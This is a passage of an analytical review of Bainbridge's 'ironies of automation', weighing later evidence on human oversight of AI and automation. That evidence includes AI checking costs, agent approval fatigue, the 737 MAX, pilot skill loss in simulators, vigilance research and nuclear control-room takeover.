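Endsley also argued that the limitations and biases of AI become harder to detect as it becomes more intelligent. Many biases come from gaps in the training data that the developers never noticed, and users know even less about the data. Users also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and look for evidence that confirms it, so they don't judge independently. One of her examples was recommendation software that led people towards conspiracy theories. This example shows that users can miss a bias, but it doesn't show that biases become harder to detect as AI becomes more intelligent.

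To establish that, researchers would have to compare systems of different ability. *Variation in Verification* (2025) did so, but used AI models as the checkers instead of people. The checkers found it easier to reject wrong answers from weaker models, which made more superficial errors, such as contradicting themselves, than stronger models did. Human experts miss many errors too, though the evidence comes from a single system. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Experts who reviewed the assessments caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments.

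Errors can become harder to find and still do less harm overall. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and people miss 40 per cent of its errors, so 4 per cent of the final answers are wrong. If a better AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and people miss 80 per cent of its errors, only 0.8 per cent are wrong. Endsley can therefore be right that people become worse at checking, even as the final answers improve.

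Endsley's last irony is that people find it harder to judge AI's trustworthiness as its language becomes more natural. People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other data. A chatbot removes these cues by blending many sources into one confident answer. Endsley cited a 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives in response to 80 of 100 questions on topics known for misinformation. The test did not examine whether readers could tell that the answers were false.

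Research on readers gives her better support. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and number of citations. This is also a problem for Endsley's proposed remedy, that AI systems identify their sources. If readers are impressed by citations they don't open, a chatbot that supplies them will gain trust even when the sources don't support its answer.

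### The cost of checking a reliable machine

Economic models suggest another reason supervision may become harder as AI improves. Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of keeping people vigilant rises rapidly as AI becomes more accurate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on their work and proves that this cost grows without limit if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work.

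Suppose an AI is wrong with probability p, and a careful person catches a share q of its errors. Checking raises the probability that the finished work is right from 1 − p to 1 − p(1 − q), a gain of only p × q. If careful checking costs the person c per task, the bonus for each correct answer must be at least c ÷ (p × q) to make the effort worthwhile. When the AI's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the necessary bonus becomes a hundred times larger. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare faults, so even well-paid inspectors may miss them.

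The same arithmetic also limits the problem. If errors become a hundred times rarer, catching them is worth a hundred times less, unless each one does great damage. Wiener and Curry had made a similar point about very reliable equipment. The paradox is therefore serious mainly in fields where a single mistake can be disastrous.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a formal version of Bainbridge's irony that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. In its model, people gain skill when they diagnose the AI's failures and lose it when they leave the work to the AI. Let h be the share of cases in which they stay engaged, π the AI's failure rate, φ the skill gained from each failure and γ the skill lost through each case left to the machine. Skill holds steady when φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives

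h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ).

If people gain ten times as much skill from one failure as they lose from one idle case, then to maintain their skill they must work through half of all cases when the AI fails one time in ten, and 91 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. This result depends on people learning less from checking a correct answer than from diagnosing a failure. If they learned equally from both, the required share would not rise as the AI became more reliable. Bainbridge made a similar but less strict point, since she thought that simulators could replace some of the missing practice.

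### Supervising AI agents

Friedrichsen's two blog posts, published by the end of 2025, follow Bainbridge's text more closely than any other recent reassessment. He compares today's enthusiasm for AI agents with the rush to automate industry in 1983, when engineers had also left many of the relevant questions unanswered. His second post discusses the remedies Bainbridge proposed.

Mitchell and colleagues also start from Bainbridge, whose operator watched a process in which very little happened. They describe the user of an AI agent, who instead receives plans, actions and requests for permission faster than anyone can review them. People respond with "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. This inattention comes from having too many decisions to make, so vigilance research on quiet displays does not explain it.

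They also point to a consequence that did not arise in chemical plants. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach the next model that careless work is acceptable. This is a plausible risk rather than an observed result. As remedies, they propose deliberate pauses that make the user think, rotation of supervisors to protect attention, and organisational measures to preserve skill. The pauses resemble Bainbridge's suggestion that a computer should work at a pace and by methods its operator can follow. Both slow the work, which is a drawback because people use agents largely to save time.

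### Hollnagel and Dekker on their own discipline

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that human factors has its own ironies because it inherited the view that people are unreliable components. The discipline therefore tries to reduce the variability of human performance through training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, all four depend on that same variability.

Their argument rests on a distinction between work-as-imagined, which is what managers, designers and the writers of procedures suppose people do, and work-as-done, which is what people actually do. The two always differ because nobody can foresee all the conditions in which people will work, so workers improvise to close the gap.

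Hollnagel and Dekker illustrate this with Richard Cook and David Woods's study of a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Its standard display did not let anaesthetists follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation technicians plugged in the sensors, labelled and zeroed them, assigned them to a particular window and called that window to the screen. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. An observer who saw only the working display could have concluded that the design was a success.

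Procedures have the same weakness, because their writers cannot anticipate every situation. Hollnagel and Dekker say there is ample evidence that breaking a rule can be safer than following it in unusual conditions. Bainbridge had already written that it is "ironic to train operators in following instructions" and then rely on them to provide the intelligence that the instructions lack.

Hollnagel and Dekker borrow an image of training from a 1959 paper by Taylor and Garvey, who compared it to the bed of Procrustes, the robber in Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit. Training makes people "shorter" when it restricts them to exactly what the job requires, and "longer" when it gives them abilities they would not otherwise have. Hollnagel and Dekker object to the shortening but accept that flying a modern airliner requires the lengthening.

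Their account of automation begins with a formal model, the finite automaton, whose current state and latest input determine its next state and output. If the machine does not recognise an input, it may do nothing or return to a default state. If it misinterprets an input, it may enter a state that nobody anticipated. Designers therefore restrict users to inputs the machine can recognise, for instance through menus, which makes the users behave like automata too.

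The mode error suspected at Strasbourg shows that a person can give a valid input and still fail. If the crew did confuse the modes, they were mistaken about the machine's state. Hollnagel and Dekker allow for this by adding that the user must also interpret the machine's output correctly.

Their alternative is the joint cognitive system, which Hollnagel and Woods published in 1983, the year of Bainbridge's paper. They defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. In a joint system, the person and the machine do this together, and the analyst studies their combined performance. In the China Airlines accident of 1985, for example, the autopilot was turning the control wheel to its limit, and the captain knew an engine had failed. Between them they had the information needed to prevent the roll, but they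 did not combine it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hollnagel and Dekker's fullest example is the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia the following year, killing 346 people in all. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, investigators attributed both crashes to a new system that automatically pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed about to stall. The system activated in error, and the pilots had not been adequately trained to turn it off.

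Hollnagel and Dekker write that Boeing insisted pilots of earlier 737s needed no training for the new model. In their account, the software was meant to smooth out the differences between the models so that regulators would certify the aircraft, but pilots and airlines "were never made aware of its existence" and so could not prepare for its failure. This claim fits the first crash better than the second, which happened after the software had become public knowledge.

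The case is an irony in Bainbridge's strict sense. Boeing added software to make retraining unnecessary, and that software created an emergency for which pilots needed training. It also illustrates work-as-imagined, since the decision not to train pilots rested on the assumption that they would fly the MAX the same way they had flown its predecessors.

The Boeing accidents are weaker evidence for the value of human variability. Hollnagel and Dekker suppose that informed pilots might have adapted and saved the aircraft, but the accidents cannot show how many would have succeeded. Neither aircraft would have crashed if the system had not activated by mistake, whatever the crews had learned. Endsley concluded instead that Boeing's cost-cutting had pushed safety down the organisation and that its managers had overlooked the limits of technology. Her explanation does not require a general theory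 of variability.

### Dividing tasks between people and machines

Hollnagel and Dekker reject the substitution assumption, which holds that a machine can simply replace a person in a task. They argue that parts are interchangeable only if they do not interact and do not wear appreciably. People and machines do interact. An autopilot that takes over the controls, for instance, also takes away the pilot's feel for how hard the aircraft is pulling to one side.

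This argument goes back to Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*. The title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", of which the Fitts list of 1951 is the best known. Dekker and Woods argued that such lists cannot help designers coordinate people with automation, because automation changes the nature of the work and forces people to adapt. They said designers should ask how people and machines can get along together rather than who does what. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, applied the argument to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. They wrote that companies often introduce automation to reduce errors and workload, but that automation also changes the kind of work people do.

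Bainbridge did not go as far as Dekker and Woods, who wanted designers to stop comparing the abilities of people and machines. She thought the Fitts list insufficient and wanted designers to consider more than relative ability, but she still considered whether a person or a machine does a task better. For example, she wrote that a computer should not issue instructions just for an operator to carry out, since a more reliable device could do that.

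De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a simple scientific theory that captures the main regularity of automation: designers automate a function when a machine does it better. They complain that theories of cooperation between people and machines are hard to test and do not specify whether an engineer should automate a given function. They also observe that people still handle diagnosis, planning and decisions in present systems, as the list predicts.

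However, Bainbridge's account, in which operators are left with the tasks designers cannot automate, predicts much the same division. Operators may have kept diagnosis because people are good at it or because designers could not automate it. Monitoring is a better test, because people do it badly and designers assign it to them anyway. Designers who followed the list's principle would not do this, so monitoring favours Bainbridge's explanation.

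De Winter and Dodou also show that critics have treated the 1951 report unfairly. Hollnagel and Dekker present Fitts as a source of the idea that people are fallible machines, but the report's foreword warned against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour. The report advised "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. It predicted that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose manual skill. It also said that a controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before.

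That last remark anticipates Bainbridge's argument about working storage by 32 years, so her account of takeover was less original than it can seem. Her contribution was to explain how operators build that understanding and why it takes time. She mentioned the Fitts list but did not cite the report itself.

Advances in machines have undermined Fitts's list more than its critics have. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls it "now well out of date", because sensors and computers have overtaken people in many of the abilities Fitts credited to humans. The method is still in use, however. In 2024 Endsley advised designers of systems that combine people and AI to exploit "what each is best at", although she also wants the two to share goals and information as a team. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) lists the division of functions among the central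 questions of automation research and describes these questions as only partly solved.

### How far "irony" can stretch

Later work on AI has also taken up the word "irony". *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) looks for ironies in how software interface designers use AI. In a conference talk, *The Ironies of AI²*, Reed (2026) presented such ironies to engineers who deal with software failures. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) proposes another irony, in which a model given a narrow task fails to mention a danger it would otherwise have reported.

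An irony in Bainbridge's sense requires an expected result and an actual result that is its opposite. To explain anything, it also requires a mechanism by which the attempt produced the opposite result. The newer claims differ in how many of these elements they include.

| Claim | Expected result | Opposite result | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge on takeover | Automation makes the operator less important | The operator handles the hardest moments unprepared | Disuse, and no current working storage |
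| Endsley on intelligence | AI that can do the whole job | None, only a shortfall | None |
| Endsley on understanding | More capable AI is easier to work with | People are less able to predict it | Machine learning leaves no readable rules |
| Hollnagel and Dekker on procedures | Uniform work with little improvisation | More need to improvise | No procedure covers every situation |
| Hollnagel and Dekker on the 737 MAX | Pilots need no new training | Pilots face an emergency without training | Software hid a difference between aircraft |

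The mechanisms in the table have little in common, so a finding that supports one does not support the others. Evidence that skills fade through disuse, for example, has no bearing on whether neural networks are opaque. Endsley would probably agree, because she presents her ironies as additions that arise from the nature of AI and treats Bainbridge's as a separate foundation. She also expected rapid technical progress and thought it would make supervision harder, so she would not regard better AI as an answer to her claims about understanding.

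Hollnagel and Dekker would probably reply that their ironies do have a common cause, which is the habit of treating people as parts of a machine. This cause fits procedures and training well but does not explain why machine learning is opaque.

Their central claim is also hard to contradict. If a worker departs from a procedure and prevents an accident, variability was an asset. If the departure causes an accident, as when the second officer of the *Crown Princess* swung the wheel from side to side, they can answer that variability must stay "within acceptable limits". The only way they give to set those limits beforehand is to study how people actually do the work. To test the claim, researchers would have to count how often departures from procedure help and how often they do harm.

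## Whether unused skills fade and long monitoring fails

Researchers can test two of Bainbridge's predictions about the individual operator without waiting for an accident. She wrote that skills deteriorate through disuse, so an experienced operator who has been monitoring an automated process "may now be an inexperienced ...". She also wrote that it is "humanly impossible" to keep watch for unlikely abnormalities. Much of the later evidence on both comes from airline pilots, whom researchers can assess in simulators against published standards.

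### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

An experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported in 1971, before Bainbridge's paper, suggested that skills fade unevenly. They trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Trainees who had learned to scan the instruments and move the controls well could still do both surprisingly well. But the trainees had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

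Airline pilots rarely go months without flying, but they may spend years watching an autopilot fly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether the same division appears in such pilots. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, through about five hours each of sessions in a full-scope simulator at NASA. All 16 had learned to fly on raw data, meaning straight from the instruments, without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer), but only two still practised this even sometimes. During the sessions, the pilot in the other seat worked for the researchers and did what he was asked but volunteered nothing.

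The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. While descending towards the airport on raw data, they strayed more than 10 knots from 7 of 48 assigned speeds and more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. With the automation flying, the figures were 4 speeds and 1 altitude. Neither difference was statistically significant, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 16. The pilots did worst with a mixture of manual and automatic control. When they abandoned a landing by hand, they missed 12 of 32 speeds with the flight director and autothrottle on, but only 2 on raw data. Lost skill should have hurt them more on raw data, so the mixture itself was probably the problem.

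The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers switched off the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one flew to it. But four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misplaced the point where they should abandon the approach, three went below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors. The pilots could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

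Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who compared other instruments | Consequence | Pilots who diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator is skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
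| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, so the difficulty was working out what it meant and acting in time. The airspeed fault resembled the one that led to the crash of Air France flight 447. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of them went on to trigger at least four warnings, and one triggered 13.

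Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggested that this training might cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had recommended in 1983 that trainers teach general strategies instead.

The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes or so whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and differences in wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in those errors. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may preserve their thinking skills by closely following what the automation does. This is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because some people are more distractible, and so both daydream more and make more mistakes.

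The study also had no earlier measurements of the same pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so on its own it cannot establish that the pilots had once been better at navigating by beacon or handling false readings. The 1971 experiment did test people before and after a period of disuse and found the same division, so forgetting is the most likely explanation.

### Studies that found losses in hand-flying

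Other researchers found that hand-flying does suffer. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave a harder test to 66 Boeing 737 pilots who had just passed a routine licence check. They had to fly an approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine failed and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then abandon the landing because they could not see the runway. The examiners rated 78 per cent of the pilots as flying to a desirable standard and the other 22 per cent as tolerable but noticeably weaker.

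Ebbatson found that the number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month predicted their performance, while their total flying hours did not predict any aspect of it. After allowing for total hours, recent practice had a correlation of −0.44 with unsteady airspeed, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. Recently practised pilots also put less energy into moving the controls, much like the experienced operators in Bainbridge's account. Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than 70 measures and found 12 significant correlations, all in the expected direction, when chance alone would have produced about four.

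Pilots who are good at hand-flying may choose to do it more often, which may partly explain the correlation. Ebbatson acknowledged that a pilot's attitude could affect how much practice they got. Some of his pilots described a "catch 22" in which they risked straying outside the limits if they disconnected the automation and losing their skill if they left it on.

Pilots have less choice about how often they land. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at one large European airline. The airline scheduled nearly all of them at random, which reduced the risk of attracting only confident volunteers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. Each pilot had to land by hand after the autopilot failed, following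 the runway's radio beams. Licensing rules allow a deviation of up to one dot on the display. Seven captains (26 per cent) and two first officers (7 per cent) exceeded that limit. The captains' typical deviation from the beams was more than twice that of the first officers.

These captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and were flying a much heavier aircraft, so the comparison could not separate the effects of practice, age and aircraft type. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann addressed the age problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots performed worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. The study did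 not remove the difference in aircraft, but it is still the best evidence that disuse erodes hand-flying skills.

Pilots' opinions are a much poorer guide. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 per cent thought that flying automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills. The 30 airline pilots in a study described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills*, by contrast, believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five basic instrument manoeuvres fell below the standard for a US airline transport licence.

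### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle had reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck's team set the limit at one dot, which a pilot exceeds well before that point. A captain who had lost some precision could therefore pass Casner's test but fail Haslbeck's. Casner's team accepted that their pilots were rusty and recommended more practice on raw data.

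Differences in recent practice can explain much of the rest. Ebbatson worked with a short-haul airline whose pilots often flew four or more flights a day, sometimes to airports where they had to fly the approach by hand. He predicted that long-haul pilots would do worse, and Haslbeck's two studies supported his prediction. Casner's pilots also flew a long-haul aircraft, but 11 of the 16 said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to maintain their skills, usually with the flight director still on.

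How well people first learned a skill matters too. All of Casner's pilots had trained thoroughly on raw data, and Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might no longer hold if airlines reduced that training. These pilots belonged to the generation that Bainbridge described as "riding on their skills", so their competence is not evidence against her prediction about later generations. The young first officers in Haslbeck's study are a better test. They had left flight school four or five years earlier and worked on highly automated Airbuses, but they flew by hand more accurately than captains with four times their experience. For hand-flying, at least, frequent practice seems to matter more than having started in an older cockpit. The study did not test these first officers on the navigation and diagnosis tasks that troubled Casner's pilots.

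Pilots do not always get the chance to practice flying by hand. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, tells airlines that continuous use of automation does not help pilots maintain manual flying skills. But according to comments in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, many airlines discourage or even prohibit hand-flying on ordinary flights. Some pilots also avoid it because they fear that the airline's flight data monitoring will record them exceeding limits.

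### A fall in detection after AI arrived

The most discussed recent evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to point out polyps during bowel examinations. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. That share fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent on days when the software was off in the three months afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

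The patients examined in the later period were also slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31 per cent lower odds of detecting an adenoma. However, the study had no comparison centres that went without the software, so anything else that changed that winter might have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

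The result also fits Bainbridge's mechanism poorly. After an initial period that the researchers excluded, the doctors performed 734 examinations with the software and 648 without it. They worked unaided almost half the time, far more than the short spell of manual control in each shift that Bainbridge recommended. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to find polyps in three months under those conditions. If the software caused the decline, it more probably changed how carefully they looked when it was off. That would be a failure of attention, which Bainbridge's remedy of regular practice would not prevent.

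Not all the evidence from colonoscopy points to a decline. Okumura and colleagues also studied doctors who used detection software, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on their work, calls the result a "reassuring signal". Doctors can also learn what to look for from software that points out polyps. Bainbridge wrote less about this possibility in her paper.

The evidence therefore supports her prediction about skill only in part. She was right that people lose the "refinements of gain and timing" first, since unpractised pilots hold their speed and path less precisely. But calling such a pilot "an inexperienced one" goes too far for hand-flying, because nearly three-quarters of the long-haul captains stayed within the licensing limits on about three landings a month. She was justified in writing only that the veteran "may" have become inexperienced. Her claim that knowledge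 fades without use has stronger support, from both the 1971 experiment and the 747 simulator. Losing knowledge also matters more for takeover, because an operator who can steady the process may still be unable to work out what is wrong with it.

### Mackworth's clock

Bainbridge based her claim about attention on research that began in wartime. Radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing targets towards the end of their watches, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a watch should last. According to *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of the research for Sandia National Laboratories, such failures of sustained attention were first identified in combat.

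Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank white dial and a single black pointer. The pointer moved one step a second and took 100 steps to go round the dial. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps instead of one. Observers sat alone for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and later researchers have reproduced it in many laboratory tasks.

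Mackworth thus found that performance fell early and then levelled off. His observers were still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals in their second hour, so the experiment does not support the word "impossible". He also found that the decline largely disappeared when observers were told straight away whether they had caught or missed a signal, so they must have been able to detect the jumps throughout.

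The clock also differs from a control room in that a double jump was over in a moment, whereas a faulty reading usually stays on the display. If an operator has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a faulty reading on each check, the chance of noticing it within ten independent checks is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. But the checks may not be independent. Someone who has stopped looking at an instrument may continue to neglect it, as the crew did when their Boeing 777 slowed on its approach to San Francisco in 2013.

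### Complacency in busy people

Mackworth's observers had nothing to do but monitor, whereas Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who monitored automation while busy with other tasks. Their volunteers, who were not pilots, steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified cockpit simulation while an automatic system looked after a set of engine gauges. They had to step in if the system failed to correct a fault.

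The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, who caught about a third of its failures. For others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes, and they caught about 82 per cent. In a second experiment the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure even when the reliability was constant. The volunteers could therefore monitor the system, but they gave it too little attention when other tasks also needed their attention.

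Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and later research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks to do, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. Training that exposes people to failures of an automatic aid helps somewhat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people trained this way checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, although they did not check everything they should have.

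The volunteers whose automation varied in reliability monitored it better, apparently because they trusted it less. This complicates Bainbridge's objection to a proposal to make the computer fail more often so that operators stayed alert. Bainbridge called the proposal a mistake because operators would stop trusting the computer. Staging failures during training is a sensible compromise, since it teaches caution without making the working system worse.

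A missed failure does not prove complacency, which in this report means checking a system less than its reliability warrants. A person with several duties may be right to spend little time on a machine that seldom fails, so a researcher must first establish how often that person should have checked it. Moray and Inagaki raised this objection in 2000, and it applies to many of the early experiments. The objection does not show that human monitoring is reliable, however, because even someone who divides their attention sensibly will miss some rare failures.

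### From the laboratory to the cockpit

A broader objection is that the vigilance decrement may be partly a product of the laboratory. Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that observers' performance falls because they adjust sensibly to a tedious task that someone else forces on them, not because they lose a capacity. He compares the decrement to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment, and holds designers responsible for removing the need for such monitoring. Mackworth's finding about feedback supports him. Bainbridge would probably have accepted much of this, since she also blamed the design of the job. But the danger is the same whether operators stop watching a reactor's instruments because they can't concentrate or because they have sensibly stopped trying.

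People at work also seldom do nothing but watch. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, noted that lifeguards and prison guards often have to stop watching to deal with other duties. To study monitoring in a more realistic setting, they observed the 16 pilots from the 747 skill study. This time the pilots had to monitor while a colleague flew, and call out as the aircraft approached each assigned altitude. Airlines had formalised this monitoring role after a crew in 1972 became so absorbed in a burned-out light bulb that they did not notice their airliner descending into the Florida Everglades.

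The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent, and only one pilot made them all. Their performance did not decline during each monitoring period, which lasted about 16 minutes on average. That is shorter than Bainbridge's half-hour, but laboratory studies usually find most of the decline within the first 15 minutes. The pilots avoided this decline because other tasks kept interrupting them, but the interruptions also caused misses. Pilots made 82 per cent of the callouts when free to monitor and 42 per cent when talking or operating equipment.

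When pilots had no other task, their thoughts were off the flight in 43 per cent of checks, compared with 10 per cent when they were busy. They often put off daydreaming until no callout was due. It did no measurable harm during the approach to the airport, which offered many such breaks. During the earlier descent, when callouts came close together, pilots who soon afterwards reported wandering thoughts had made 68 per cent of their callouts, compared with 91 per cent for those who reported thinking about the flight.

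Automation was not clearly to blame for the daydreaming, and the pilots' role mattered more. The monitoring pilots' thoughts wandered about as much when their colleague was flying by hand as when the autopilot was on. With the automation on, both pilots were in effect watching it, but pilots were off-task in 21 per cent of checks when responsible for flying and 41 per cent when responsible for monitoring. Bainbridge had allowed for something similar in a parenthesis that her readers rarely mention. She wrote that manual operators notice changes in the variables they control but may be "equally poor" at noticing changes in others.

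The callout experiment tests only part of Bainbridge's claim. The pilots knew that each altitude was coming and had to remember to announce it, whereas she was writing about abnormalities that may never come. The pilots missed a quarter of these routine, expected events, which suggests that people would do worse with rare, unexpected ones, but Casner and Schooler did not test that. They also could not attribute 12 of the 35 misses to either interruptions or wandering thoughts.

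Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" was too strong, because observers in the laboratory and pilots in the simulator both caught around three-quarters of what they were watching for, and feedback or a lighter workload can raise that figure. Her half-hour limit has also held up badly, since attention can lapse within minutes and busy people miss things as well as bored ones. Her practical conclusion still holds. A human monitor who misses about one event in four is useful as an additional safeguard, but a designer who needs a rare fault caught every time must still provide an automatic alarm.

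## Whether more automation makes takeover worse: the control room dispute

People who supervise machines may lose skill and let their attention wander. Many researchers also hold that the more of a task designers automate, the worse the operator's eventual takeover will be, which is a stronger claim than Bainbridge made. The dispute over this prediction has centred on nuclear power station control rooms, where the operators' equipment has changed a great deal since 1983.

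### From wall panels to screens

The operators Bainbridge wrote about mostly worked in front of a wall of instruments. Every dial, pen recorder and alarm lamp had a fixed place, so an experienced operator could see at a glance which part of the plant was in trouble. From the 1980s onwards, companies replaced these walls with computer screens. A screen can present information in more useful forms, but it shows only part of the plant at a time, and operators have to page between displays to see the rest. David Woods, who studied glass cockpits with Sarter, compared this to looking through a keyhole.

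Bainbridge anticipated the problem in 1983. She wrote that operators should not have to page between displays to learn about trouble in another part of the process, or to collect the information for a single decision. She also thought that operators needed alarms to find the right part of a large plant quickly, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them.

Alarm floods began before control rooms moved to computer screens. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, in a control room full of conventional panels. But each new lamp on a panel took up space and cost money, whereas an engineer can add an alarm in software for almost nothing, so plants with computer screens tended to acquire far more alarms.

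The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 became the standard example. An electrical storm disrupted the refinery that morning. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and the operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel that could not drain. About five hours after the storm, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. None of their screens gave an overview of the process, which might have shown them where the liquid was going. EEMUA, the association of plant operators, later advised in its guide to alarm systems that people can manage up to ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset, and that more than 100 is excessive.

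The Milford Haven operators had been struggling with the plant for hours, so they were hardly out of the loop. They were getting too much information, and much of it was bad. A refinery with less automation but the same screens might have fared no better. *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010), a thesis on turbine control in Swedish nuclear plants, separates problems that come from how much of a task the machine performs from problems that come from how usable the machine is. Better displays and fewer alarms can address the usability problems. The dispute is about whether the amount of automation is itself harmful.

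Computerised procedures raised this question in the control room. Nuclear operators follow written instructions for most tests and emergencies, and for decades they read them from paper binders. A computerised system can display the current step, check the relevant readings and, in its most automatic form, carry out the step itself. The operator then supervises a machine that does much of the work the operator used to do.

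### The lumberjack effect

Researchers use "degree of automation" to describe how much of a task a machine does. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more of the work within a stage or takes on a later stage. A navigation device that shows traffic jams has a low degree of automation, one that picks the route has a higher degree, and a car that drives the route by itself has a higher one still.

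Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the best-known early experiment on takeover in 1995. Volunteers made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The five conditions ranged from no help, through advice the volunteers could accept or reject, to full automation. The system then failed, and the volunteers had to decide by themselves. Those who had worked with more automation had poorer situation awareness, which was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

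The volunteers could report the basic facts as well as people who had worked by hand, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. Bainbridge's account of working storage implies the same result, because she thought people build a picture of the process by thinking about the task. However, the volunteers did not have years of practice to draw on, and a navigation exercise has few of the complications of running a reactor.

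Christopher Wickens and his colleagues later named the general pattern the lumberjack effect. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain it with the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Their example is a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate and reduce their workload while it works, but if it fails, they should do worse than surgeons who had less help. The effect is therefore a trade-off and does not imply that less automation is always safer. A machine that helps every day and fails once in ten years may still be worth having.

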